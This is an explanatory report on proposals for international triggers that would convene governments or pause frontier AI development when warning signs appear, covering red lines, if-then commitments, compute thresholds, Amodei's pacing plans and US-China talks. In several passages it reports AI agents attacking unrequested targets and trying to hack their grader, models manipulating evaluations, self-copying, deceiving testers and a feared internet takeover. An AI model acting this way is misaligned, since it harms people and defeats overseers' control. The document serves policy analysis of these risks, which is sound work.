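# Pre-agreed international triggers for responding to warning signs of dangerous AI

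## What a pre-agreed trigger is and where governments stand

A pre-agreed international trigger is a commitment several states make in advance that a specific warning sign from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will start a specific collective response. The warning sign might be a test score, a serious incident or a measured change in how AI companies work. The response might be anything from an emergency meeting to a halt to training new models. States agree on the rule beforehand so that they don't have to negotiate it during a crisis. Other fields already have similar arrangements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and reports its findings to governments, and the head of the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency. AI has no equivalent as of early December 2026, although scientists, companies and governments have been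 proposing parts of one since 2024.

The proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A small number of companies, mostly American or Chinese, build these models. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training begins, so it is easy to write into a rule, but it is only an indirect guide to what the finished model can do. Capability evaluations test this more directly. In this context they usually test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. Many of the proposals stem from a fear of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes.

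Automated AI research, the use of AI models to design and improve the next AI models, could shorten the time available to respond to warning signs. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a 2026 letter in which people from the leading companies wrote that those companies believe they are close to automating this work, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the letter. It asked for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary, rather than for a pause, because every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down on its own. A trigger that binds several states could ease that pressure, since each could slow down knowing that the others have promised to do the same.

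### The six pieces of a trigger

Suppose five states sign an agreement about automated AI research. The example and its numbers are invented, but any working trigger needs an entry in each of the same six rows.

| Piece | What it settles | In the invented agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What to watch | The share of a fixed set of research tasks that a company's best model completes without human help |
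| Threshold | The value at which a response is due | 60 per cent, on two tests a fortnight apart |
| Measurer | Who runs the test, and with what access | A joint team from the five states' AI testing institutes, working inside the company |
| Declarer | Who has authority to find that the model has met the threshold | A panel of seven scientists, by four votes |
| Action | What follows, and how fast | Within 72 hours each state orders its companies to stop training runs above an agreed size |
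| Release condition | What someone must show before the action ends | The company proves to the panel that its monitoring catches nine in ten of the sabotage attempts that testers plant |

Measuring a warning sign and declaring that the trigger has been met are separate jobs. If the joint team reports 61 per cent with a margin of error of three points, somebody still has to decide whether that counts as 60 per cent under the agreement, and the agreement has to name who may decide. The release condition, which determines when the pause ends, is easy to forget, but a state that signs without one does not know whether it has accepted a pause of three months or thirty years.

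The invented agreement is an automatic trigger because, once the panel has voted, the halt follows without a new political decision. The panel still exercises judgement, but only about whether the model has met the threshold. Changing one row so that the five governments must meet within 72 hours, instead of stopping anything, would make it a convening trigger. This kind of trigger only requires governments to notify each other or meet, and leaves open what they do next. A government gives up much less by signing a convening trigger, but the other signatories can also rely on it much less.

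The closest things to working triggers today are AI companies' frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies linking dangerous capabilities of a company's models to protections it will apply. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of at least twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver, G42 and NVIDIA. Most of the policies describe a level of capability that would pose severe risk and call for new protections, and the company uses its evaluation results to judge whether a model has reached that level. These policies therefore have an indicator, a threshold and an action, in the form known as an if-then commitment. For the most part, however, the same company chooses the test, interprets the result and decides how to respond, and twelve of the policies also include a procedure for changing the policy. An international trigger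 would have to give at least some of those powers to someone outside the company.

### Warning signs, incidents, thresholds and red lines

Public debate uses "warning sign", "incident", "capability threshold" and "red line" almost interchangeably, but they mean different things, as the example of an AI model copying itself without permission shows. If a model tries to copy itself to another machine in a laboratory test and fails, that is a warning sign, which is evidence that danger may be approaching although no harm has been done. If a model gets a working copy of itself onto a stranger's server, that is an incident. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a rule requires some response, such as being able to self-copy in, say, half of test attempts, whether or not the model has ever done so outside a test. A red line is an outcome or use of AI that states agree must never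 occur, such as an AI system replicating without human approval, whether or not they also agree on a response.

A red line can therefore exist without any agreed way to detect or respond to a breach. In 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. This is a red line between the two countries that matter most here, but the public commitment does not specify who would measure compliance, who would declare a breach or what the consequence would be.

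Thresholds also come in several kinds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, compares thresholds of compute, capability, risk and outcome. An outcome threshold is defined by a threat scenario, such as a malicious user obtaining a pathogen, and is met if access to the model would let that user bring the scenario about. The Forum finds that capability thresholds have become the most common kind for biological risk in company frameworks, because capability tracks danger better than compute does and is easier to measure than risk. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which reports an expert survey and a public consultation, also treats compute thresholds, capability thresholds and red lines separately.

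A red line can serve as the threshold of a trigger only if it can be tested, however many governments endorse it, and some red lines are easier to test than others. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, divides them into lines on uses, which restrict people (no mass surveillance with AI), and lines on behaviours, which restrict how developers design systems (no help with biological weapons, whatever the user asks). For each line, the essay recommends marking what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then working through cases to narrow the grey area. This approach suits unapproved self-copying, which consists of identifiable actions. It is a poor fit for "power-seeking", because a model that asks for more computing time to finish a user's job is, in a sense, seeking power.

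### From Beijing to Paris

The modern history of the idea starts with scientists. In March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* in Beijing. It proposed five red lines. No AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or take actions that unduly increase its own power. Nor should any system be able to replicate or upgrade itself without explicit human approval and help, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other four lines.

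Three of the five lines depend on what a system is able to do, so they are effectively capability thresholds. The line on deception is unusual because it protects the testing that the other lines depend on, since a model that can fool its testers can hide how close it is to crossing them. The scientists also outlined a system in which each government would register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross a line, and a country's access to global markets would depend on whether its rules passed an international audit. Registration at a threshold is itself a small trigger, though a domestic one, and the statement did not give numbers for the thresholds.

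Governments adopted this vocabulary two months later. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* reports that 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, committing them to work on identifying shared risk thresholds that frontier AI systems must not cross without effective mitigation. Twenty technology organisations also made a voluntary pledge to set their own thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The states' commitment was to identify what the first two rows of the table describe. The pledge did not specify any collective action if a threshold was crossed.

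Two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make them operational, with robust enforcement. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The campaign gives examples of possible red lines, from AI control of nuclear launches to systems that nobody can switch off, but doesn't endorse any particular one. It cites company frameworks as a precedent, including OpenAI's, which calls for halting further development of models above a critical level of hacking ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

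Even if the campaign had fully succeeded, it would not necessarily have produced a trigger. The campaign envisions a treaty with a list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent body to oversee it, while national governments license developers and punish violations. This design covers measurement well but mostly leaves open what the signatories would do together when an AI model crossed a line in one of their countries.

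The deadline is 31 December 2026, and governments are about to miss it. The organisers had also set a lower bar for the same date: a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint ministerial statement launching them. By early December there was no public sign of either. The campaign's own account of its first months describes workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty. It reports that six dangers came up at every workshop (help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children), which shows some agreement about what to fear but not an agreement between states.

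Governments signed looser texts in the autumn of 2026. In September, leaders and ministers from twenty countries, together with the President of the European Commission, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which raises the possibility of an institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A declaration followed on 9 November. France, the host, published it through the Élysée as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published the same text with a list of signatories as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The list names nine governments, including France, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, and nine companies. The signatories commit themselves to rapid alert systems and a common framework for evaluating models, and the developers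 promise mechanisms to shut down models under their control, even during training. The text usefully separates "AI control incidents" from "other material precursor signals of serious harm", so it envisages reports before anything has gone wrong. But it sets no value at which a report becomes due and no step that governments must then take, and they agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism is needed.

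Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported CeSIA's complaint that the declaration lacks enforcement power. CeSIA is not neutral, since it helps run the red lines campaign, but the declaration's text supports the complaint. It matters at least as much that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In September, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). He added that the United States would watch the technology closely.

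In early September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres closed a summit in Barbados on 23 November by asking member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, by late 2027, under independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His request is broader and vaguer than a list of red lines. He asked for a shared understanding of the risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about incidents and near misses.

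### What the treaties contain

Declarations are not legally binding, and as of December 2026 no treaty in force is publicly known to tie an AI indicator to a multilateral action. The obvious candidate is the framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius. It is the first binding international treaty on AI, but it is not yet in force. Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, must ratify it, and a further three months must then pass. On 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, but only the European Union had ratified it. Even if four more signatories had ratified it the next day, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

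The treaty's entry into force would not supply a trigger either. Under Article 16, each party assesses for itself whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. Article 3 excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use, where the first signs of a dangerous new capability would probably appear. It also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. The parties will have a conference that a majority of them can convene, and they must exchange relevant information about significant effects of AI. These provisions could in principle be developed into a trigger for convening the parties, but no indicator currently activates them.

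There are four positions on how to fill the gap. One group wants states to agree now on thresholds that would trigger a slowdown when models reach them. A second would use thresholds only to bring governments together, and let them decide how to respond. A third wants to halt development before any warning sign appears, because they think the signs may come too late or not at all. A fourth is sceptical of advance agreements, and doubts that states will honour them or that anyone can write sensible ones for a technology that changes this fast. The groups disagree about facts as much as values: whether testers can detect danger in time, whether thresholds still work once developers have reason to game them, how much harm a false alarm would do, whether a technical finding leads to collective action, and whether governments will keep their promises when a great deal of money and power is at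 stake.

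## The case for agreed thresholds that start a slowdown

Governments, companies and scientists disagree about how close dangerous AI is, and they would have to settle that question before agreeing to slow down today. They could agree to slow down once a particular capability appears without settling it, which for supporters of slowdown thresholds is the main reason to negotiate them now.

### If-then commitments

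Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy research institute. Under such a commitment, if an AI model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and will delay release or further development if it needs more time. In Karnofsky's main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Y requires that even a determined user reliably fails to get that advice from the model, and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. A developer that can't ensure both should neither release such a model nor keep a copy of it.

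Karnofsky calls X a tripwire capability. The protections can be required before a model reaches it. Most tests are easier than the real task, so a developer can leave a buffer by acting when the results suggest that the capability is near.

The political argument for such a promise is that people can support it even if they disagree about when, or whether, the capability will arrive. Those who expect it soon also expect strong protections soon, while those who think it is decades away or will never come expect the promise to require little more than some testing.

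Governments that disagree about how likely the capability is to appear can both gain from the agreement, provided false alarms are rare or inexpensive. Let p be a government's estimate of the chance that the capability appears while the agreement is in force, B the harm that slowing down would then prevent, C the cost of slowing down and t the cost of testing. Joining is worth p(B − C) − t to that government. Suppose, for illustration, that B is 1,000, C is 100 and t is 1. A government that puts p at 60 per cent expects to gain 539 and one that puts it at 2 per cent expects to gain 17, so both should sign even though their forecasts differ by a factor of thirty. Now add a 20 per cent chance that the trigger fires when there is no danger, at the same cost of 100. Each government's expected gain falls by 20, so the first still expects to gain 519 but the second expects to lose 3.

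It also depends on agreement about B. A government that wants an AI hacking capability for its own military may see that capability's arrival as a gain, regardless of when it expects it.

In mid-2024 most discussion of if-then commitments concerned voluntary promises by companies, but Karnofsky presented them as a general framework that governments could use too. Regulators could enforce the same commitments, he argued, and early experience could feed into national and perhaps international rules. For that, somebody has to choose the tripwires. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six:

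- advising a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state programme with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging chemical or biological weapons
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective, for example in votes changed per dollar
- dramatically improving the hacking operations of a state programme with moderate resources
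- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable, previously unknown software flaws
- automating or dramatically accelerating research and development on AI itself

He chose them by five criteria. There must be a plausible account of how the capability leads to harm, and the protections must be hard enough to need advance preparation. The potential damage must be very high, by which he means a real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. The description must be precise enough to design a test from, and the capability must be one that could appear fairly soon.

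The fourth criterion led Karnofsky to propose "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within about a year. One example tests whether a model can guide an amateur through an entire harmless laboratory task that is as difficult as making a biological weapon. If a model passes, developers have no practical way left to show that it lacks the dangerous capability, so Karnofsky thinks they should assume that it may have it. This would be useful for an international trigger because the parties would agree in advance to assume that a model may be dangerous when further testing can't settle the question.

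Some of the six look easier for rival powers to agree on than others. The United States and China both have reason to keep terrorists and smaller states from acquiring new weapons. Automated AI research is harder to agree on, since both countries want its benefits. It is also the most pressing of the six, because companies report that it has already begun.

### A conditional treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and outlines a new treaty with two stages. The first stage is a compute threshold. A developer that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computation comes under international oversight, but does not have to stop. In the second stage, auditors examine the model and the company's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government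 bodies that test advanced models, oversees these audits, and the institutes have the authority to pause development if they find the risks unacceptable.

The design uses compute only to pick out the few projects worth examining, which it does well, and leaves the decision to stop to people who have examined the model. The same network of technical agencies would take the measurements, declare that a threshold has been crossed and act on it, which makes the trigger fast because no government has to call a meeting. But these agencies would then have the power to halt some of the world's most valuable companies, and much would depend on how they judged what is "unacceptable" and how well they could resist the governments that fund them.

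Earlier proposals relied more heavily on compute thresholds, which differed by a factor of up to 10,000. Scholefield and colleagues report that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed regulating models above 10²¹ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about 300 times the lowest of these thresholds. Domestic rules have been looser, with the European Union's AI Act using 10²⁵ and President Biden's executive order on AI using 10²⁶.

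Several of these plans set further thresholds. Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10²³, and nobody to develop them above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil would hand development to an international consortium at 10²⁴. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues define their thresholds by risk instead of compute, with a joint laboratory above a "tolerable" level and a prohibition above an "unacceptable" one until adequate controls exist. The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues is milder, because companies that pass the audits can still build very large models.

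Any compute threshold also goes out of date, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. A fixed threshold therefore gradually lets more dangerous models through. Miotti and Wasil propose that their treaty's members meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for revisions as often as every couple of months, which is far faster than treaty members normally reach agreement. A treaty could give the job to a technical body, as the AI Act does with the EU's AI Office.

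The review also describes a dispute about who has to prove what. The researcher Righetti wants tests convincing enough that policymakers and the public would accept a pause based on the results, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts with access to a model can do the work a bioweapon requires. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence that their models are safe. A trigger can use both standards, requiring strong evidence of danger before a slowdown starts and strong evidence of safety before it ends.

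### Negotiating when to brake

The United States and China would still need a reason to agree to be bound. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational for either country only if it is confident enough that the other is restrained too. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, Washington loses an advantage in what may be the most important technology of the century, and Beijing faces the same risk in reverse.

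She does not expect the two governments to agree on surveillance, censorship, military uses or a permanent speed for AI development, and she thinks they don't need to. Neither government gains from losing control of systems that copy themselves, build their own successors, evade oversight or enable biological or cyber catastrophe. So they should negotiate the conditions for slowing down, but not the ordinary speed of development. She argues that the slowdown has to start when agreed indicators show that a dangerous capability is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, because by the time a model can escape control, it may be too late to intervene.

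Wagman suggests five early indicators: rapid growth in how much AI research AI systems do by themselves, increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, unusual increases in the use of computing power, and development practices that leave people less able to see what autonomous systems are doing. Outsiders might notice a surge in computing power, but they would need access to the company to see the other four. None of the five has a numerical threshold, so negotiators would have to put values on "rapid", "sharp" and "unusual" before a government could know what it had signed.

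Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is the better choice. She cites as a precedent the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. She once chaired its risk group.

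The FATF's standards are not a treaty. Experts from its member countries visit one another's countries, check whether the laws there meet the standards and work in practice, and publish the results. A country with serious gaps goes on a public list, usually called the grey list, with a plan for closing them. The black list names the few countries the FATF considers most dangerous to the financial system, and the FATF can call on its members to take countermeasures against them. The FATF does not impose fines, but banks in other countries look harder at payments to and from a listed country or turn the business away, which makes trading and borrowing slower and more expensive. To get off the grey list, a country must carry out its plan and let assessors confirm this on a visit.

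No government has to take another's word at any point. In an earlier Fortune article, Wagman (2026) wrote that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) system is far from perfect but changed behaviour at scale without decades of treaty ratification, because the coalition behind it was wide enough to make evasion costly. *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, by Shankar, recommends it as a model for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary principles for AI developers.

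An AI version might have states inspect each other's oversight of AI companies and publish a list of those that fall short. Chip makers, cloud providers and large customers would then have to restrict their dealings with companies in those states. The list would need to be able to include the United States and China, where almost all the frontier AI companies are, but neither has ever been on the FATF's grey list. The grey list hurts because most countries depend on banks in New York, London and Frankfurt. The FATF is also slow. Its evaluations take more than a year, whereas a brake on automated research might have to work within days, so it is a better model for punishing a state that fails to brake than for the brake itself.

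### Amodei's proposals, domestic and international

The most prominent recent plan for slowing down comes from Amodei (2026), who heads a company that the plan would slow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote in September that two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system that graded their work. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

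He proposed action at three levels. The first is inside companies, where independent evaluators would have roughly the access of an employee, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. The second is among companies in democratic countries, which would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Where the law prevents this, their governments would help. The third, and the only one that would bind China, is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and verifiable.

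*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing in general. Passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that Amodei has in mind a US federal bill that would set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Amodei's essay again supports coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls in place, and it praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, but its specific rules would apply only to the United States.

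The speed limit is the most concrete of them. Lifland (2026) quotes its text in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for a period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The government could also block training, internal use or release when a model presents an unacceptable risk to the public.

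Unlike most triggers, the waiting period ends after a set time, whether or not anyone has shown that the model is safe. That makes it easier to negotiate, because nobody has to agree on what counts as evidence of safety, but it protects less. It would also apply to every much stronger model, including ones whose tests show nothing alarming. In that respect it resembles the general speed limit that Wagman advises rivals not to negotiate.

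The available estimates suggest that a waiting period would cause only a short delay. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calculates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Both estimates come from one uncertain model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Still, both delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger.

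Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, "as an experiment" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) points to the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies, though Amodei says the period may grow. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic rule cannot be enough. If that is right, a domestic waiting period is useful mainly because a government that already enforces one can offer the other side a tested rule as a starting point for an agreement.

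### A worked trigger for automated AI research

The invented five-state agreement from the opening had one threshold and one action. The fuller version below adds earlier, milder steps before the pause. It is an illustration, and none of its numbers come from a real proposal.

The indicator is still the share of research tasks that a company's best model completes unaided. Other indicators, such as code output, are easier to collect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. But a company can produce more code without letting AI choose what to investigate, so code output could rise steeply while people remained in charge of the research, or level off just as they lost control of it.

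The joint team and the seven-member panel keep their roles. The team now runs the test every three months and whenever the company finishes training a much stronger model.

| Step | Threshold | What must happen | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 30 per cent on one test | The company tells its government within 72 hours, and that government tells the other four within a week. Testing becomes monthly | Until two tests in a row fall below 30 per cent |
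| Waiting period | 45 per cent on one test | The company may not use the new model to improve the capabilities of other models | 90 days for each new model |
| Pause | 60 per cent on two tests a fortnight apart | Within 72 hours all five governments order their companies to stop the named training steps | 90 days, which the panel can renew for up to a year in total |

During the pause, companies may not start or continue pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, above an agreed amount of compute. They also may not use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to make a model better at AI research, or run experiments that AI agents have designed and launched without a person's approval. They may still sell their existing models, fix security flaws and do safety research. As before, the pause ends early if a company's monitoring catches nine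 in ten planted sabotage attempts.

Suppose a model scores 33 per cent in January. The other governments are told within about ten days, but nothing stops. In April its successor scores 48 per cent, so the company must not use that model for capabilities research until July and must carry on with the January model. In August a third model scores 62 per cent, and two weeks later it scores 64 per cent on fresh tasks. The panel votes five to two that the threshold is met, and three days later large training runs stop in all five countries, including at companies whose own models scored 20 per cent.

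The two-test rule makes a false alarm less likely, but it also makes it easier to miss a model that has reached the threshold. If each test has 200 independent tasks, a model whose true success rate is 55 per cent will score 60 per cent or more about 9 per cent of the time on one test, and less than 1 per cent of the time on two in a row. But a model whose true rate is exactly 60 per cent will reach that score on both tests only about 28 per cent of the time, and one at 65 per cent about 88 per cent of the time. Larger tests would measure the true rate more precisely, but to get the margin of error down to three points, the testers would need about 1,000 tasks, all kept secret from the companies.

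Negotiators would fight over almost every entry, and the threshold might not be the hardest to agree on. A pause that binds every company freezes the current ranking, so the country in front would favour it, while the country behind would want only the leading company to stop. Joint testing teams would put American and Chinese officials inside each other's laboratories. A likely compromise is for each state to test its own companies by a common method and share the results, which is easier to accept but also much easier to cheat on. Military projects raise the same problem more sharply, and exempting them would give states the most obvious place to continue development in secret.

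The exemption for safety research would also be hard to apply, because work on making a model more reliable often makes it more capable, and someone would have to rule on each project. States could instead cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to AI research of any kind, which Lifland's group favours. No one would then have to judge each project's purpose, but the cap would slow safety work too.

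The agreement must also specify what happens on day 90. If the pause lapses unless the panel renews it, four scientists must keep finding grounds to delay an industry while under heavy pressure from their governments. If the pause continues until the companies meet the release condition, it could last for years because nobody knows how to build good enough monitoring. The one-year limit in the table is a compromise, but a government that fears loss of control would object that the danger doesn't end after a year.

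## The case for thresholds that convene governments

To negotiate an automatic pause, governments have to settle the hardest questions in advance, such as which projects are exempt and what happens on day 90. A convening trigger lets them settle those questions when they meet. Its supporters expect governments to accept a duty to notify each other and meet long before they accept an automatic pause. They also think that while tests are this imprecise, people who can weigh all the evidence will make better decisions than they would by following a fixed number.

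In the earlier example, two governments put the chance of a dangerous capability at 60 and 2 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm, the first expected to gain 519 from an automatic slowdown and the second expected to lose 3, so the second would refuse to sign. Suppose the trigger instead calls a meeting, at a cost of 1, and the governments then slow down in half of the cases where the danger is real and in none where it isn't. Slowing down when the danger is real is worth 900, which is the 1,000 of harm prevented less the cost of 100. The doubtful government's expected gain is half of 2 per cent of 900, or 9, which leaves about 8 after the costs of testing and meeting, so it signs. The worried government's is half of 60 per cent of 900, or 270, which leaves about 268 after the same costs. That is roughly half of the 519 it expected from the automatic slowdown, but it could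 not have had that agreement without the other government's signature.

This only works if governments at the meeting can tell real danger from false alarms. If they slowed down in half of all cases, whether or not the danger was real, the doubtful government would expect to lose about 2 and would stay out again. The case for judgement therefore assumes that governments will have useful evidence beyond the test score, as they often would. If a model scored 58 and then 61 per cent, a rule requiring 60 per cent on both tests would not be triggered, but governments at a meeting could also look at the company's records of how the model behaves in daily use. And because a meeting requires little of them, they can set its threshold low enough to meet early.

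### The leaders' call

Norway and Finland began the most prominent call for such a trigger, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September 2026. It asks companies for mandatory testing before release, and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

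The three functions depend on one another. Standards would set the thresholds, and verification would show whether a model had met them. The wording also suggests that the institution itself would call the meeting, so no government would have to accuse another. But the signatories asked only to explore the idea and did not name a capability, a threshold value or a deadline.

The list published that day has 22 names, from twenty countries and the European Commission. Among them are the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and Bahrain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The call stayed open to other leaders. France, the United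 Kingdom and Japan signed the Paris declaration in November, but it has no convening threshold. The absence of the United States and China matters most because the signatories could meet about an American or Chinese model, but the government with the power to stop its training would not take part.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Separately, China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, as CCTV News (央视新闻) reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

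Days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents in almost identical words. The White House announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), provides for a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and for "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ChinaTechNews reprinted the AI passage in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" instead of "SI" and "in November" instead of "by November". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the two terms probably mean the same thing, but a working rule would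 need one definition of the systems it covers.

Neither government has published a list of the incidents it must report. Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026) reported that before the summit American officials wanted a mechanism for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, but did not say what would trigger a notification. By November Bessent was describing a way for either government to quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on what qualifies, who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert.

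Chinese commentary was more specific about the gaps. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account belonging to China's state broadcaster, cited a person close to the Chinese negotiators who said the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. The account listed the open questions: which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what to do if a side fails to report. It also called for a common classification of risks, since the two countries can't coordinate if they disagree about what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control.

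It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as a separate session. ChinaTechNews reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He also said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release. A week later the governments had still not announced a date for a separate session.

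Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The guardrail Bessent described afterwards was that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. His account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), doesn't mention the incident channel. The understanding extends the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons to military action more broadly, but it is a red line and doesn't oblige either side to report anything. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next dialogue for that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

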